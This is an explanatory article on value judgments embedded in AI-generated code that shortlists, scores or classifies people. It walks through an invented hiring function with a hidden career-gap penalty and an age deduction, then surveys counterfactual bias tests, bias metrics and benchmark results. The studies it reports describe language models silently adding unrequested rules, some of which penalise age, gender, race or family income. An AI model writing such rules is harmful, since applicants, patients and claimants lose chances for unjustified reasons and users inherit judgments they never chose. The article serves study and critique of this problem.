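# Harmful value judgments in AI-generated code that ranks, screens or classifies people

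## How a program comes to judge people

Generated decision code is software, written by a language model, that ranks, screens, scores or classifies people. An employer might use it to shortlist applicants, a hospital to order a waiting list, or a city to decide which households get a subsidy. Programs have done this work for decades, but until recently people wrote them. Now a manager or developer can type a sentence or two of English, and a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) returns a working program within seconds. The program applies its rules to everyone whose record it processes, and some of those rules contain judgments about people that nobody asked for.

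Language models already write a large share of ordinary software. Much of it comes from coding agents, which are language models that plan, write, run and revise software over many steps with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), coding agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. In the survey behind JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), over 15,000 professional developers estimated that agents had fully written about 47% of their code on average. This figure is approximate because it comes from self-reports in broad bands. Neither figure separates code that makes decisions about people from other code.

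### From a sentence to a program

Developers train a language model to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text that includes source code. Further training makes it follow instructions. The model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token from those likely to follow the request and the answer so far. When someone types "write a function that shortlists applicants", the likely continuation is a complete function that follows a familiar pattern. It loops over the applicants, scores them on a few fields such as experience and education, and compares each score with a threshold.

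A request for a program that judges people contains almost none of the detail the code needs. Someone can ask a colleague to "pick out the strong applicants" because the colleague knows the job and can ask questions. A program has to compare each applicant with a specific number, such as a minimum score. If the request doesn't include that number, the model writing the code supplies one.

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls such a filled gap an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code behaves as though it were true, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the code behave differently on at least one input. In 180 programs that models had written from ambiguous requests, Wu found at least two of these assumptions in every program and an average of 3.8. Short programs have them too. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target,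 GPT-4o chose, in seven lines of code, whether to return the numbers or their positions, what to do if several pairs fit, what to return if none does, and whether to save memory or time.

Wu sorts the assumptions into six categories: input checks, data formats, error handling, storage, speed and security. None of them covers judgments about people, because the benchmark consists of general programming tasks. So the average of 3.8 measures how often models fill gaps, not how many value judgments they make. But the same three conditions apply to value judgments.

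A careful human contractor would ask about gaps in a request before filling them. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of research on programming by plain-language description, cites a finding that code models went ahead without asking a question in over 63% of ambiguous cases. That figure is old by the field's standards, and the more recent *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ask better clarifying questions than the underlying models do on their own. It still recommends that models clarify requirements before building, because developers often send high-level requests. Even a sensible question about a shortlisting function might concern the file format rather than what makes an applicant good.

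People are also poor at noticing the details a model has filled in. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people who had taken courses in software requirements one of two small Python tasks to do with GPT-4o. A third prompted however they liked. Another third first completed a template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest used a longer template with added fields for edge cases, tie-breaking rules and things the program must never do. The short template reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%, while the long one reduced them by 47.2%. Participants who did not have to specify these details overestimated the correctness of their code by about 23 percentage points.

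The tasks in that experiment were finding meeting slots and checking whether resources were sufficient for a set of requests, so the researchers could write down acceptable answers in advance. A shortlist is harder to test because there may be no agreed answer to compare it with, which makes an unstated choice easier to miss.

### A shortlisting program, line by line

Suppose an employer makes the request above and gets back the following Python function, an invented example short enough to examine in full.

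```python
def shortlist(applicants):
    passed = []
    for a in applicants:
        score = min(2 * a.get("years", 0), 20)
        if a.get("degree"):
            score += 10
        if not a.get("career_gap"):
            score += 5
        if score >= 25:
            passed.append((score, a))
    passed.sort(key=lambda p: p[0], reverse=True)
    return [a for score, a in passed]
```

The function creates an empty list and scores the applicants one at a time. It awards two points for each year of experience, up to 20, so years beyond the tenth add nothing. A degree in any subject adds ten points, and having no career gap adds five. Applicants with 25 points or more go on the list, and the last two lines sort it from highest score to lowest and return it.

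Two hypothetical applicants each have six years' experience and a degree, and their records differ only in that the second has a career gap. The first scores 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 and passes, while the second scores 12 + 10 = 22 and fails. The second applicant lost five points for the career gap, although the employer never mentioned career gaps.

The arithmetic has a further consequence, which is easiest to see from the number of whole years of experience an applicant needs in order to pass:

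| | No career gap | Career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 5 years | 8 years |
| No degree | 10 years | never passes |

An applicant with no degree and a career gap fails even with thirty years in the trade, because the program caps experience at 20 points and the applicant cannot earn points any other way. This rule results from the combination of the cap, the weights and the cutoff (the score at or above which a person passes). No single line contains it, so a reader who checked each line separately could easily approve them all.

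These twelve lines reflect choices about inputs, weights and a cutoff. The inputs are experience, a degree and a career gap, though a work sample or a reference would have satisfied the request just as well. The weights make a degree count as much as five years of work, and a gap cancels two and a half years. The cutoff is 25. Both of the applicants above would pass at 22, and neither would at 28.

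The judgments in how the code handles missing data and ties are less conspicuous. If a record has no entry for years of experience, the code assumes zero, and if it has no entry for a degree, the applicant gets none of the ten points. But a missing entry for career gap counts as no gap and earns the full five points, so an applicant who leaves that question blank scores higher than one who truthfully answers yes. Python's sort keeps applicants with equal scores in their original order. If the employer interviews only the first ten people on the list and several tie for tenth place, the order of the original file, perhaps alphabetical, decides which of them gets the last interview.

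### When a choice is a judgment, and when it does harm

An applicant's career gap is a fact, but deducting five points for it is a normative judgment, meaning a choice about what ought to count for or against a person. Evidence can inform that choice but can't settle it. An employer who learned that people with gaps tend to leave sooner would still have to decide whether to hold that against an individual applicant.

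Where the model's judgments come from is a matter of its training. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that language models carry values which users did not choose, and which come from the training process and from companies' design decisions. A user who takes the output for neutral information may adopt those values without knowing it. Their essay concerns advice, for instance on whether a symptom needs a doctor, and they concede that evidence of people handing over consequential decisions is still thin. In code, the borrowed value outlasts the conversation. It runs on every new record until somebody edits the line. (Human programmers have also altered policies while putting them into code, so the problem is older than language models.)

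Much of the research looks at judgments that involve a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or religion that a decision should not be based on, according to the law or the design of a study. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) gives the example of two versions of a function that picks team leads. One selects every candidate whose gender is "male", and the other selects candidates with a leadership score of at least 90. The first is a plain case of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

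Basha and colleagues label the second version unbiased. That is fair as a contrast with the first, but the second version also contains judgments, because somebody had to decide what goes into a leadership score and choose the number 90. It could also produce disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule burdens one protected group much more than another. So could the shortlisting program. It never reads an applicant's sex, so it contains no disparate treatment on its face, but if women who apply are far more likely than men to have career gaps, for example because they took time out to raise children, a smaller share of the women will pass.

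A choice that nobody requested is not necessarily harmful. Any program that shortlists people by score needs a cutoff, and someone will fall just below it wherever it is set. Basha and colleagues borrow J. Anthony Blair's distinction between bias that people can avoid and bias that comes with having any perspective at all. Having a cutoff is bias of the second kind. Here, a judgment counts as harmful when it denies a person a chance for a reason that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Such reasons are not limited to protected attributes, since a rule can be arbitrary and damaging even when it affects every group equally.

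The career-gap penalty does badly by this standard, though an employer in a fast-moving technical field could reasonably defend it by saying that skills fade. The penalty is the same whenever the gap occurred, so a candidate loses as many points for a year out in 2009 as for a year out in 2025. The program also penalizes the same absence twice. Someone who spent two years caring for a parent has already missed out on four points for the experience they did not gain (unless they had reached the cap), and then loses another five. An employer worried about outdated skills would do better to use a skills test.

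Some employers would keep the penalty after thinking about it, and applicants or a court could then demand their reasons. If the model added the penalty and nobody noticed, the employer may have no reasons to give.

### Writing a rule and deciding a case

A company could also have a language model read each application and decide, without writing a program. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentFairBench*, collecting 7,909 decisions from four models in hiring, lending and medical triage on profiles that differed only in the person's name. They found a small effect in hiring, where profiles with names that suggest a white man scored lowest. They describe this as a property of those models and "not a general finding".

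When a model decides case by case, no file lists the weight it gives each characteristic, so researchers have to estimate the weights from its decisions. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had one of Google's Gemini models rate freelancers against project briefs, then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each characteristic moved the score. The cutoff isn't written down either, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) collected both yes-or-no shortlisting decisions and scores out of 100 from several models and searched for the cutoff that best reconciled the two. It ranged from 53 to 73, depending on the model. All four models also picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it was shown second.

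The shortlisting program, by contrast, gives the same record the same score every time, and anyone who opens the file can find the 5 and the 25. Generated decision code is therefore easier to inspect than a model that reads applications one by one. But the code also applies a bad judgment uniformly. Every applicant with a declared gap misses out on the five points on every run, whereas a model reading each application might not penalize every gap. The uniformity could extend across employers if many of them send similar requests to the same model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise that possibility for AI advice and expect varied prompts and a mix of models to reduce the uniformity, as they presumably would for code.

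Being able to inspect a file only helps if somebody does so, and reviewers are busy. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of software work at 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity but made code review a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The extra comments suggest that reviewers are still reading what they approve. But they are mostly looking for bugs, and the career-gap line runs without error. It would pass any test that did not compare applicants with and without a gap.

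## The counterfactual test for bias in generated rules

The simplest way to find out whether a program treats men and women differently is to run it on two records that are identical except for sex and compare the results. This is the counterfactual test, and most studies of generated decision code build their definition of bias on it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, stated it for a function with several inputs, one of which is a protected attribute. If p and p′ are two values of that attribute and "rest" stands for all the other inputs, the program f is biased on the attribute when

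f(rest, p) ≠ f(rest, p′)

for at least one choice of p, p′ and rest. An unbiased program returns the same result for every such pair.

The test compares a program's outputs only with each other, so it works for shortlists and other decisions that have no agreed right answer. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) traces the definition of bias to two ideas from earlier fairness research: causal discrimination, where changing a characteristic changes the outcome, and demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same chance of a good outcome. The counterfactual test checks only for causal discrimination. The shortlisting program therefore passes the test for sex, because it never reads an applicant's sex, even though it penalizes career gaps.

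Now suppose the model had also put a rule about age into that program, just before the comparison with the cutoff of 25:

```python
        if a.get("age", 0) > 50:
            score -= 3
```

An applicant over 50 who would have scored 27 drops to 24 and fails, while one who would have scored the maximum of 35 drops to 32 and still passes. The rule changes the outcome only for applicants over 50 who would otherwise have scored 25, 26 or 27. Applicants without a degree could score at most 25, so nobody over 50 without a degree can now get onto the list, however long they have worked.

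### Running the code, reading it, or asking a model

Ling and colleagues built a testing system called Solar, which *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) later extended. Solar gives a model a list of a person's attributes, with their possible values, and the header of a yes-or-no function such as "suitable for journalist". The model writes the body. Solar then creates profiles that differ only in gender, runs the function on each and reports bias if the answers differ. It does the same for race, religion and the other protected attributes, which the papers usually call "sensitive". In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a function that accepted journalism majors unless they were transgender.

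Huang and colleagues take their test values from the generated programs. Their tool finds the values that each program compares an input with, such as an age of 30 or 50, pools them with values from other programs, and tries the combinations. Three ages and two genders give six pairs that differ only in age and three that differ only in gender.

Running the code shows what it does, but only on the records tested. If every test applicant scores either below 25 or above 27 before the deduction, the age rule never changes a result and the program passes. The code also has to run. Huang and colleagues had two people examine programs that crashed, with a third to settle disagreements, while Solar excludes them from its count. When Huang and colleagues checked their automated tests by hand on one model's programs, all 141 cases of bias the tests had reported were real, and the tests had missed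 12 more.

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the source code without running it. The study shows a model an example function that starts a score at zero and adds or subtracts points, then asks for a similar function to evaluate a group such as engineers. Because the answers tend to follow the same pattern, a tool called get_score can search them for conditions that involve a sensitive attribute and change the score. The tool records how many points each group gains or loses. It agreed with human annotators 96% of the time. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tool because test records may never reach some branches of a program.

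Reading the code would reveal the three-point deduction for older applicants even if it changed nobody's result. But a search for score changes could miss a harsher rule, such as a line that skipped applicants over 50, because that line would change no score.

Neither approach suits a machine learning pipeline, which is code that selects input columns, trains a predictive model on past data and applies it to new people. No line in such a program awards points for being male. A paired test would require researchers to train a model for every generated program, which takes a lot of computing. Searching for the word "race" isn't enough, because the code may load that column and drop it later. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore used another language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, to identify which inputs influence each program's prediction, and matched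 its answers against a list of sensitive attributes. On 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, this method was right 98% of the time.

That method shows that an attribute is among the inputs, but not that it affects the output. A pipeline with race among its inputs counts as biased even if the trained model gives race no weight. Bui and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they are measuring the risk of discrimination.

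### How many results have to change

Under a strict reading of the definition, a program is biased if a single pair of records gets different results. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) instead run each program on a whole dataset, change everyone's protected attribute, and calculate the percentage of people whose result changes. They call the program biased only if this figure is at least 10%. If the age rule changed the results of 8 applicants in 100, they would call the program unbiased, even though it would fail the strict test.

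Chen and colleagues adapt their threshold from the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. The rule says that an employer may be discriminating indirectly if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Chen and colleagues take the 20% shortfall as an upper limit for changed results, treat changes of a few per cent as noise, and set their threshold between the two. They admit that no theory determines the right number.

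The analogy is weak because the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, while the 10% threshold applies to the share of results that change. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants would pass if they were all under 50, but only 12 would pass if they were all over 50. Eight results change, which is below the threshold, but the selection rate for older applicants is only 60% of the rate for younger ones, well below four fifths. The more selective a program is, the more easily a seriously biased rule can stay below the 10% threshold.

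The label also depends on who is in the dataset. The age rule might change nobody's result in a dataset of highly experienced graduates, but most results in a dataset of applicants who score close to 25. Chen and colleagues ask for programs that always give the same output for the same input, so if eight people fail after a change of age, the cause is the age rule and not random variation.

A threshold still has some merit. Solar builds its test people from every possible combination of values, so a program could fail the strict test because of a combination that no real applicant has. Counting the people affected is a sensible way to decide which programs to worry about first, but a poor way to decide whether a program contains a rule about age.

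### From single programs to scores

The usual headline figure is the Code Bias Score (CBS), the share of generated programs that a study labels biased:

CBS = 100 × biased programs ÷ programs counted

The score did not originally use a counterfactual test. In *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete functions with headers such as one for finding "disgusting people" by ethnicity. They had people label the completions, trained a classifier on the labels, and counted a program as biased if the classifier was at least 50% confident that it was. Later studies changed the rule for counting a program as biased but kept the score's name. The last column of the table shows how each rule would classify the shortlisting program with its age deduction, assuming the deduction changes the results for 8 in 100 test records.

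| Study | A program counts as biased if | Counted among | Verdict on the age rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a trained classifier is at least 50% confident | all programs | depends on the classifier |
| Huang and colleagues | any paired result differs | all programs, with people judging those that crash | biased |
| Rabbi and colleagues | any paired result differs | programs that run | biased |
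| Chen and colleagues | the share of changed results meets a 10% threshold | all programs | unbiased |
| Bui and colleagues | a sensitive attribute influences the result, counted separately for each attribute | all programs | biased on age |

A CBS of 60% in one paper and 30% in another therefore doesn't show that the first paper's models are more biased. The figures also depend on the tasks, and on whether a study reports each attribute separately or counts a program as biased if it fails on any of them. Repeated runs of one model can also give very different figures, depending on how the runs are counted. Huang and colleagues report CBS_U@K, the share of prompts for which at least one of K programs is biased, and CBS_I@K, the share for which all K are. For GPT-4-turbo and age, five runs per prompt gave 84% on the first measure and 18% on the second, compared with an ordinary CBS of 52%.

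Sun and colleagues use a similar share, which they call the bias rate (BR). It is the number of programs in which at least two groups receive different points, divided by the number of all programs. To measure how lopsided the points are, they adopt preference entropy (PE) from *FairCoder*. Divide each group's points by the total, so that the K groups have shares p₁ to p_K that add up to 1. Then

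PE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

A PE of 1 means that every group gets the same number of points, and 0 means that one group gets them all. If a program gives 5 points for being a man and 3 for being a woman, the shares are 0.625 and 0.375, and PE is about 0.95. The two-point difference could decide a lot of cases in a program with a cutoff, even though this PE is close to 1.

Shares don't work with negative numbers, so when the lowest score is zero or below, Sun and colleagues subtract it from every group's score and add a tiny constant. This has odd effects. If men get 2 points and women get none, PE falls almost to zero, though the gap is the same two points as before. For the age rule, with young, middle-aged and older applicants on 0, 0 and −3, PE is about 0.63, and it would still be about 0.63 if the deduction were 30 points, which would exclude everyone over 50.

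Two combined scores have nearly the same name and can give very different impressions. Sun and colleagues define a fairness score:

FS = (1 − BR) × PE

Du and colleagues define FairScore as R + E − R × E, where R is the share of responses that leave out the sensitive attribute and E is preference entropy. They reason that a model is fair if it either leaves the attribute out or treats the groups evenly. If 60 of 100 programs ignore sex and the other 40 give men and women different points, with a preference entropy of 0.95, then R is 0.6 and FairScore is 0.6 + 0.95 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.98.

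Solar's developers also wanted to know whether a program uses the right information, so they introduced Pass@attribute:

Pass@attribute = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of task-related attributes the code uses, and FN is the number it leaves out. TN is the number of sensitive attributes the code leaves out, and FP is the number it uses. The journalist function that excludes transgender people uses the applicant's major but not communication skills, and it uses gender but none of the other six sensitive attributes. Its score is (1 + 6) ÷ 9, or 78%. Rabbi and colleagues call the measure coarse-grained because it doesn't check whether the code uses an attribute correctly.

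Some measures capture the direction and strength of bias. Solar's Bias Leaning Score divides the number of prejudicial references to one group by the number of biased programs, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores indicates how one-sided a model is. Liu and colleagues' earlier UnFairness Score compares only two groups, such as "White" and "Black". Chen and colleagues' average minimum change ratio estimates how small a change in an attribute can alter a result. For attributes without a natural order, the ratio is one divided by the number of possible values. A change of sex therefore counts as 0.5 and a change among eight loan purposes as 0.125, which makes loan purpose look more influential only because it has more categories.

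### When the right answer depends on a sensitive attribute

Chen and colleagues tried their test on every attribute in a German credit dataset, including the size of the loan. When the model could choose its inputs, 90% of its programs were "biased" on the loan amount and 21% on sex. They consider the first figure reasonable and the second a problem, and most people would agree. The test produced the same kind of result in both cases, so telling them apart requires a judgment about what ought to matter to a lender.

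That judgment is easy for sex and credit, but harder for a program that invites people to bowel cancer screening from the age of 50. The program fails the counterfactual test on age, but passing would make it worse, because the risk of the disease rises with age. Sun and colleagues therefore class age as sensitive in hiring and as an ordinary input in medical treatment. Solar's developers also adjust their lists for each task, and they treat age as related to granting licences.

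Employment status is one of Solar's seven sensitive attributes, yet "employee status" is also listed as a related attribute for its social-benefit tasks, as it must be if one of those benefits is for people who have lost their jobs. Rabbi and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a language model review and repair the generated programs. Over three rounds, bias on every other attribute fell below 4%, but bias on employment status fell only from 22% to 17%. They say the reviewing model tended to accept employment status as "contextually justified" when it appeared alongside rules about income, and treat this as a failure of the reviewer. The reviewer may have been right for some benefit programs, but the overall figure doesn't separate those from programs that reject unemployed people for no good reason.

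The counterfactual test also ignores the direction of a rule and the reason for it. Du and colleagues reasonably list parental income as sensitive in university admissions, since most of the models they tested awarded extra points to applicants from rich families. But a program that gave extra points to applicants from poor families, to allow for worse schools, would also fail the test. Du and colleagues also report that GPT models sometimes added points for women in male-dominated occupations, with the explanation that this promotes gender diversity. People disagree about whether that is bias or a remedy, but a bias rate counts it the same way as a bonus for men.

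The last case is a program that predicts something about people but doesn't give them anything or take anything away. Chen and colleagues ask models for functions that estimate whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they treat sex as a protected attribute. If men earn more than women in the population, a function that uses sex may be more accurate. Its estimate is a factual claim about what someone earns, not a judgment about what they deserve, and an economist who ran it on census records would deny nobody a job or a loan.

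A function that predicts income from sex could become a harmful value judgment if an employer used it to set starting salaries, because the employer would be paying women less on the grounds that other women are paid less. Huang and colleagues' income tasks include choosing appropriate salary levels for employees, so even within this group, sex can be a predictor in one program and a reason for lower pay in another. Predictions can also be plainly wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT wrote a function that assessed whether people were poor using only their age.

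### Who decides what counts as sensitive

These cases support an objection to the benchmarks. Researchers who list an attribute as sensitive have decided that it ought not to count, which is the same kind of normative judgment they are looking for in the code. Their judgments differ, even among the three studies that use Adult, a set of US census records for predicting income. Bui and colleagues treat race, sex and age as sensitive. Chen and colleagues add region and marital status. Huang and colleagues' list includes region, education and occupation, but not marital status. By that list, the ten points that the shortlisting program awards for a degree are bias, and a requirement that surgeons have medical training would also count as bias.

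Chen and colleagues take their protected attributes from statutes such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Britain's Equality Act 2010, which gives the list more authority than a researcher's opinion. But laws apply to particular decisions, contain exceptions and need interpretation. For the German credit data, Chen and colleagues cite Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and protect only sex, although the article also lists age, which the dataset records.

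Bui and colleagues take their lists from earlier fairness research and offer a better defence. They accept that a program may have a legitimate use for a sensitive attribute, such as checking for or correcting bias, but they argue that any such use needs an explicit justification, and that better predictions alone are not enough in high-stakes decisions. Every generated pipeline in the sample they read used the sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors, with no attempt to make the results fairer.

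This defence works because it doesn't require anyone to agree that age is always irrelevant. There is a reason for the age rule in the screening program but not for the one in the shortlisting program. However, the defence changes a CBS into a count of programs that need a justification, and some of them may have a good one.

Rabbi and colleagues add a practical argument for leaving an attribute out when in doubt. A program that omits something the task needs gives visibly wrong results, which somebody can fix, while one that wrongly includes a demographic attribute runs without an obvious error. Leaving the attribute out seems right as a default for writing code, provided that someone who knows the task checks the omissions, because a benefits program that ignored employment status, for example, could turn away the people it was supposed to help.

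### Inputs that the test leaves alone

Even with a perfect list, the counterfactual test cannot detect a proxy, an unprotected input that correlates with a protected attribute, as postcode often does with race. Changing the sex on an applicant's record does not change the career gap, so the shortlisting program returns the same answer. Rabbi et al. and Bui et al. acknowledge this limit, and Sun et al. therefore call their bias rate a conservative estimate.

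Rabbi and colleagues also say that their test does not capture bias against combinations of attributes, because it changes one attribute at a time. A rule that penalized only women over 50 would still produce different results when Solar changed a person's sex or age. The scores would therefore show some bias on sex and some on age, but they would not show that younger women and older men were unaffected.

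## Generated rules that name a protected group

An explicit rule is a line of code that names a protected attribute and changes the outcome based on it, like the three-point deduction for applicants over 50. Most experiments on generated decision code have looked for such rules. The share of programs that contain one ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the attribute, the model and, largely, what the researchers asked for.

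### From loaded words to plain requests

The earliest of these experiments, by Liu and colleagues, used strongly leading prompts. Each prompt began with two finished functions, one that picked out bad cars and one that picked out delicious apples (red ones above a certain size), and ended with the first line of a third, such as `find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)`, for the model to complete. They combined negative, positive and comparative adjectives with eight attributes to make 392 prompts, and collected ten completions of each. Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub's Copilot coding assistant at the time, had a CBS of 82.64%. Two families of smaller models, InCoder and CodeGen, scored between 9.36% and 62.65%.

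Those figures show that the models could write such code, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work. The prompt names an attribute and asks for a judgment based on it, so the natural way to finish the function is to pick a group. Annotators marked a program as biased if it named any real group. Flattering adjectives produced as much bias as insulting ones, with Codex scoring 82.38% on randomly chosen positive words and 81.90% on negative ones.

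The scores also depended heavily on the example functions. When Liu and colleagues removed both of them, the CBS fell to 0% for both InCoder and CodeGen. With one example, it was 9% for InCoder and 14% for CodeGen. It rose to 32% and 39% with two examples, and to 40% and 53% with three. The apple function shows the model how to fill in a value for a named attribute, and a model that continues the pattern writes "Hispanic" where the example had "red". Du and colleagues point out that later models usually refuse such requests.

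Huang and colleagues left loaded words out of their prompts. They had GPT-4 draft 1,000 scenarios in each of three areas (income, employability and health insurance), then removed duplicates, irrelevant tasks and anything that invited bias, such as a request to predict creditworthiness from gender. Each of the remaining 334 prompts asked for a function and listed attributes that the model "may choose to use", including age and gender.

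The five models, all from 2023, still wrote many explicit rules. The share of functions with a rule about age ranged from 12% for Google's PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison to 52% for GPT-4-turbo. For gender, the range was 13% to 49%, and Anthropic's Claude-instant-1 had the highest share. GPT-4 wrote a function called `assess_employability` that gave candidates aged between 30 and 50 a high chance of being employed, although nothing in the request called for an age band.

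Depending on the model, between 19% and 77% of functions were biased on at least one attribute. This range overstates the problem because it includes education and occupation as sensitive attributes. The separate figures for age and gender are more informative.

### Hiring, university places and medical priority

Du and colleagues used tasks closer to real decisions. In their FairCoder benchmark, models write functions that score candidates for 540 occupations, score applicants to 320 university majors, and rank patients for 95 medical treatments. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows how often the functions used each sensitive attribute.

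| Decision | Attribute | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gender | 20% | 4% |
| | Race | 13% | 0% |
| | Age | 19% | 8% |
| University admission | Gender | 44% | 37% |
| | Race | 9% | 1% |
| | Parents' degree | 23% | 22% |
| | Parents' income | 36% | 40% |
| Medical priority | Gender | 37% | 43% |
| | Race | 23% | 18% |
| | Insurance | 27% | 22% |
| | Patient's income | 27% | 35% |

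GPT-4o did well on hiring, where discrimination by race and gender is most familiar, but much worse elsewhere. Two in five of its admissions functions used the parents' income, and 43% of its medical functions used gender, even though Du and colleagues had kept only treatments they considered gender-neutral.

The example function in these prompts awards points for every attribute on its list, so a model that copied it would award points for gender and race too. That makes GPT-4o's 0% for race in hiring more impressive. It also means that the higher figures partly measure how closely a model follows an example.

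SocialBias-Bench, the benchmark that Rabbi and colleagues built around Solar, covers a wider range of decisions. Its 343 tasks concern social benefits, university admissions and awards, staff development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. The wording is neutral, and the prompt gives a list of attributes but no example function. Four models wrote five programs for each task, with these results overall and for some of the seven attributes:

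| Model | Any attribute | Age | Employment status | Education | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.58% | 31.25% | 33.24% | 34.64% | 20.93% | 19.42% |
| PaLM-2-CodeChat-bison | 40.06% | 21.81% | 10.44% | 11.55% | 14.69% | 10.44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 14.69% | 22.74% | 17.84% | 5.25% | 4.31% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 28.34% | 10.50% | 17.49% | 13.94% | 10.90% | 7.81% |

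The prompts make it easy to write a rule about a sensitive attribute. In the task about journalists, seven of the nine listed attributes are sensitive, so a model choosing at random would usually pick one of them. A competent programmer given the same list would still see that a journalist's religion is irrelevant, but 16% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs had a rule about religion.

### Which groups the rules favour

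The group that the rules favour varies by model, and it is not always one that has historically held the advantage. In Rabbi and colleagues' results on race, GPT-3.5-turbo's rules tended to favour Black people, CodeChat-bison's white people, CodeLlama's Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku's Hispanic and Asian people. All four models had the same tasks, so the differences come from the models. Rabbi and colleagues attribute them to training data and alignment (later training that shapes a model's behaviour), which is plausible, although they did not vary either one. An employer who switched to another company's model could therefore change which group the code favours without changing the request.

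A model that rarely uses race can still be very one-sided when it does. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest CBS on race, at 4.31% of its output, but the strongest leaning. That 4.31% is only about 70 programs, so the leaning was measured on a small sample.

Du and colleagues found more agreement between models on age and social class. In hiring, most models gave more points to younger candidates. In admissions, every model gave more points to applicants whose parents held advanced degrees, and most also favoured applicants from rich families.

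By contrast, most of the models they tested preferred women in admissions, and all but one preferred women for occupations that women already dominate. Most also prioritized women and Black patients in the medical functions. Such a rule could reflect an attempt to correct for past neglect, a belief about who is at greater risk, or a stereotype, and a reader can't tell which from the points alone.

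A model's bias when it screens résumés directly does not necessarily predict the direction of bias in the code it writes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models that screened résumés without writing a program. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but in Rabbi and colleagues' tests its code favoured Black people. The tasks differed in many ways, so this single contrast does not establish a general pattern, but it is a reason not to substitute a résumé audit for testing code.

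### Why race drops out and age stays

Chen and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between attributes. They tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini with the Adult census records, the German credit data, and COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. For each dataset, they listed the available attributes, told the model to choose which were essential, and generated 100 functions.

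On the census data, 99% of GPT-4o's functions were biased on age, 93% on marital status and 78% on sex. Gemini's figures were 100%, 93% and 84%. Neither model produced any functions biased on race or region. These functions only predict income. On the credit task, which is closer to a decision, the figures for sex were lower, at 21% for GPT-4o and 32% for Gemini.

The zeros for race in Chen and colleagues' study don't appear to hide many weak rules, though the 10% threshold could have hidden them. Judging by the study's average change ratios, altering a person's race changed GPT-4o's result in well under 1% of cases, while altering their sex changed it in about a third.

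The other experiments show a similar but weaker pattern. Each range below runs from the lowest model to the highest.

| Study and task | Age | Sex or gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, all tasks | 12–52% | 13–49% | 1–3% |
| Du and colleagues, hiring | 5–48% | 4–48% | 0–42% |
| Rabbi and colleagues, all tasks | 11–31% | 5–21% | 4–19% |
| Chen and colleagues, income | 99–100% | 78–84% | 0% |
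| Chen and colleagues, reoffending | 75–82% | 69–74% | 7–20% |

The rows use different counting rules, so figures are best compared within a row. Race has the lowest figure in most rows. One exception is CodeLlama-13B, which used race in 42% of its hiring functions and age in only 5%.

Part of the gap in Huang and colleagues' results may come from the choice of denominator. They list race as an attribute only in the income data, which supplied 93 of the 334 prompts, but they divide by all 334. If race was an option only in those 93 prompts, its rate is 3% to 11%, not 1% to 3%. (The paper is inconsistent on this, because the one template it prints, for employability, also includes race.) Occupation, the other attribute with low scores, also appears only in the income data. Even the recalculated figures for race are well below those for age.

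Models keep age and marital status but leave out race, which also correlates with income in the United States. Predictive value alone therefore does not explain which attributes they keep.

A better explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid racial distinctions in particular. GPT-4o used race in none of its hiring functions, while some older open models used it often. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are most cautious about attributes that people widely recognise as protected. The résumé audit is also consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's models favoured white applicants in 2023 and slightly favoured Black applicants in 2024, and the gap had disappeared by 2026.

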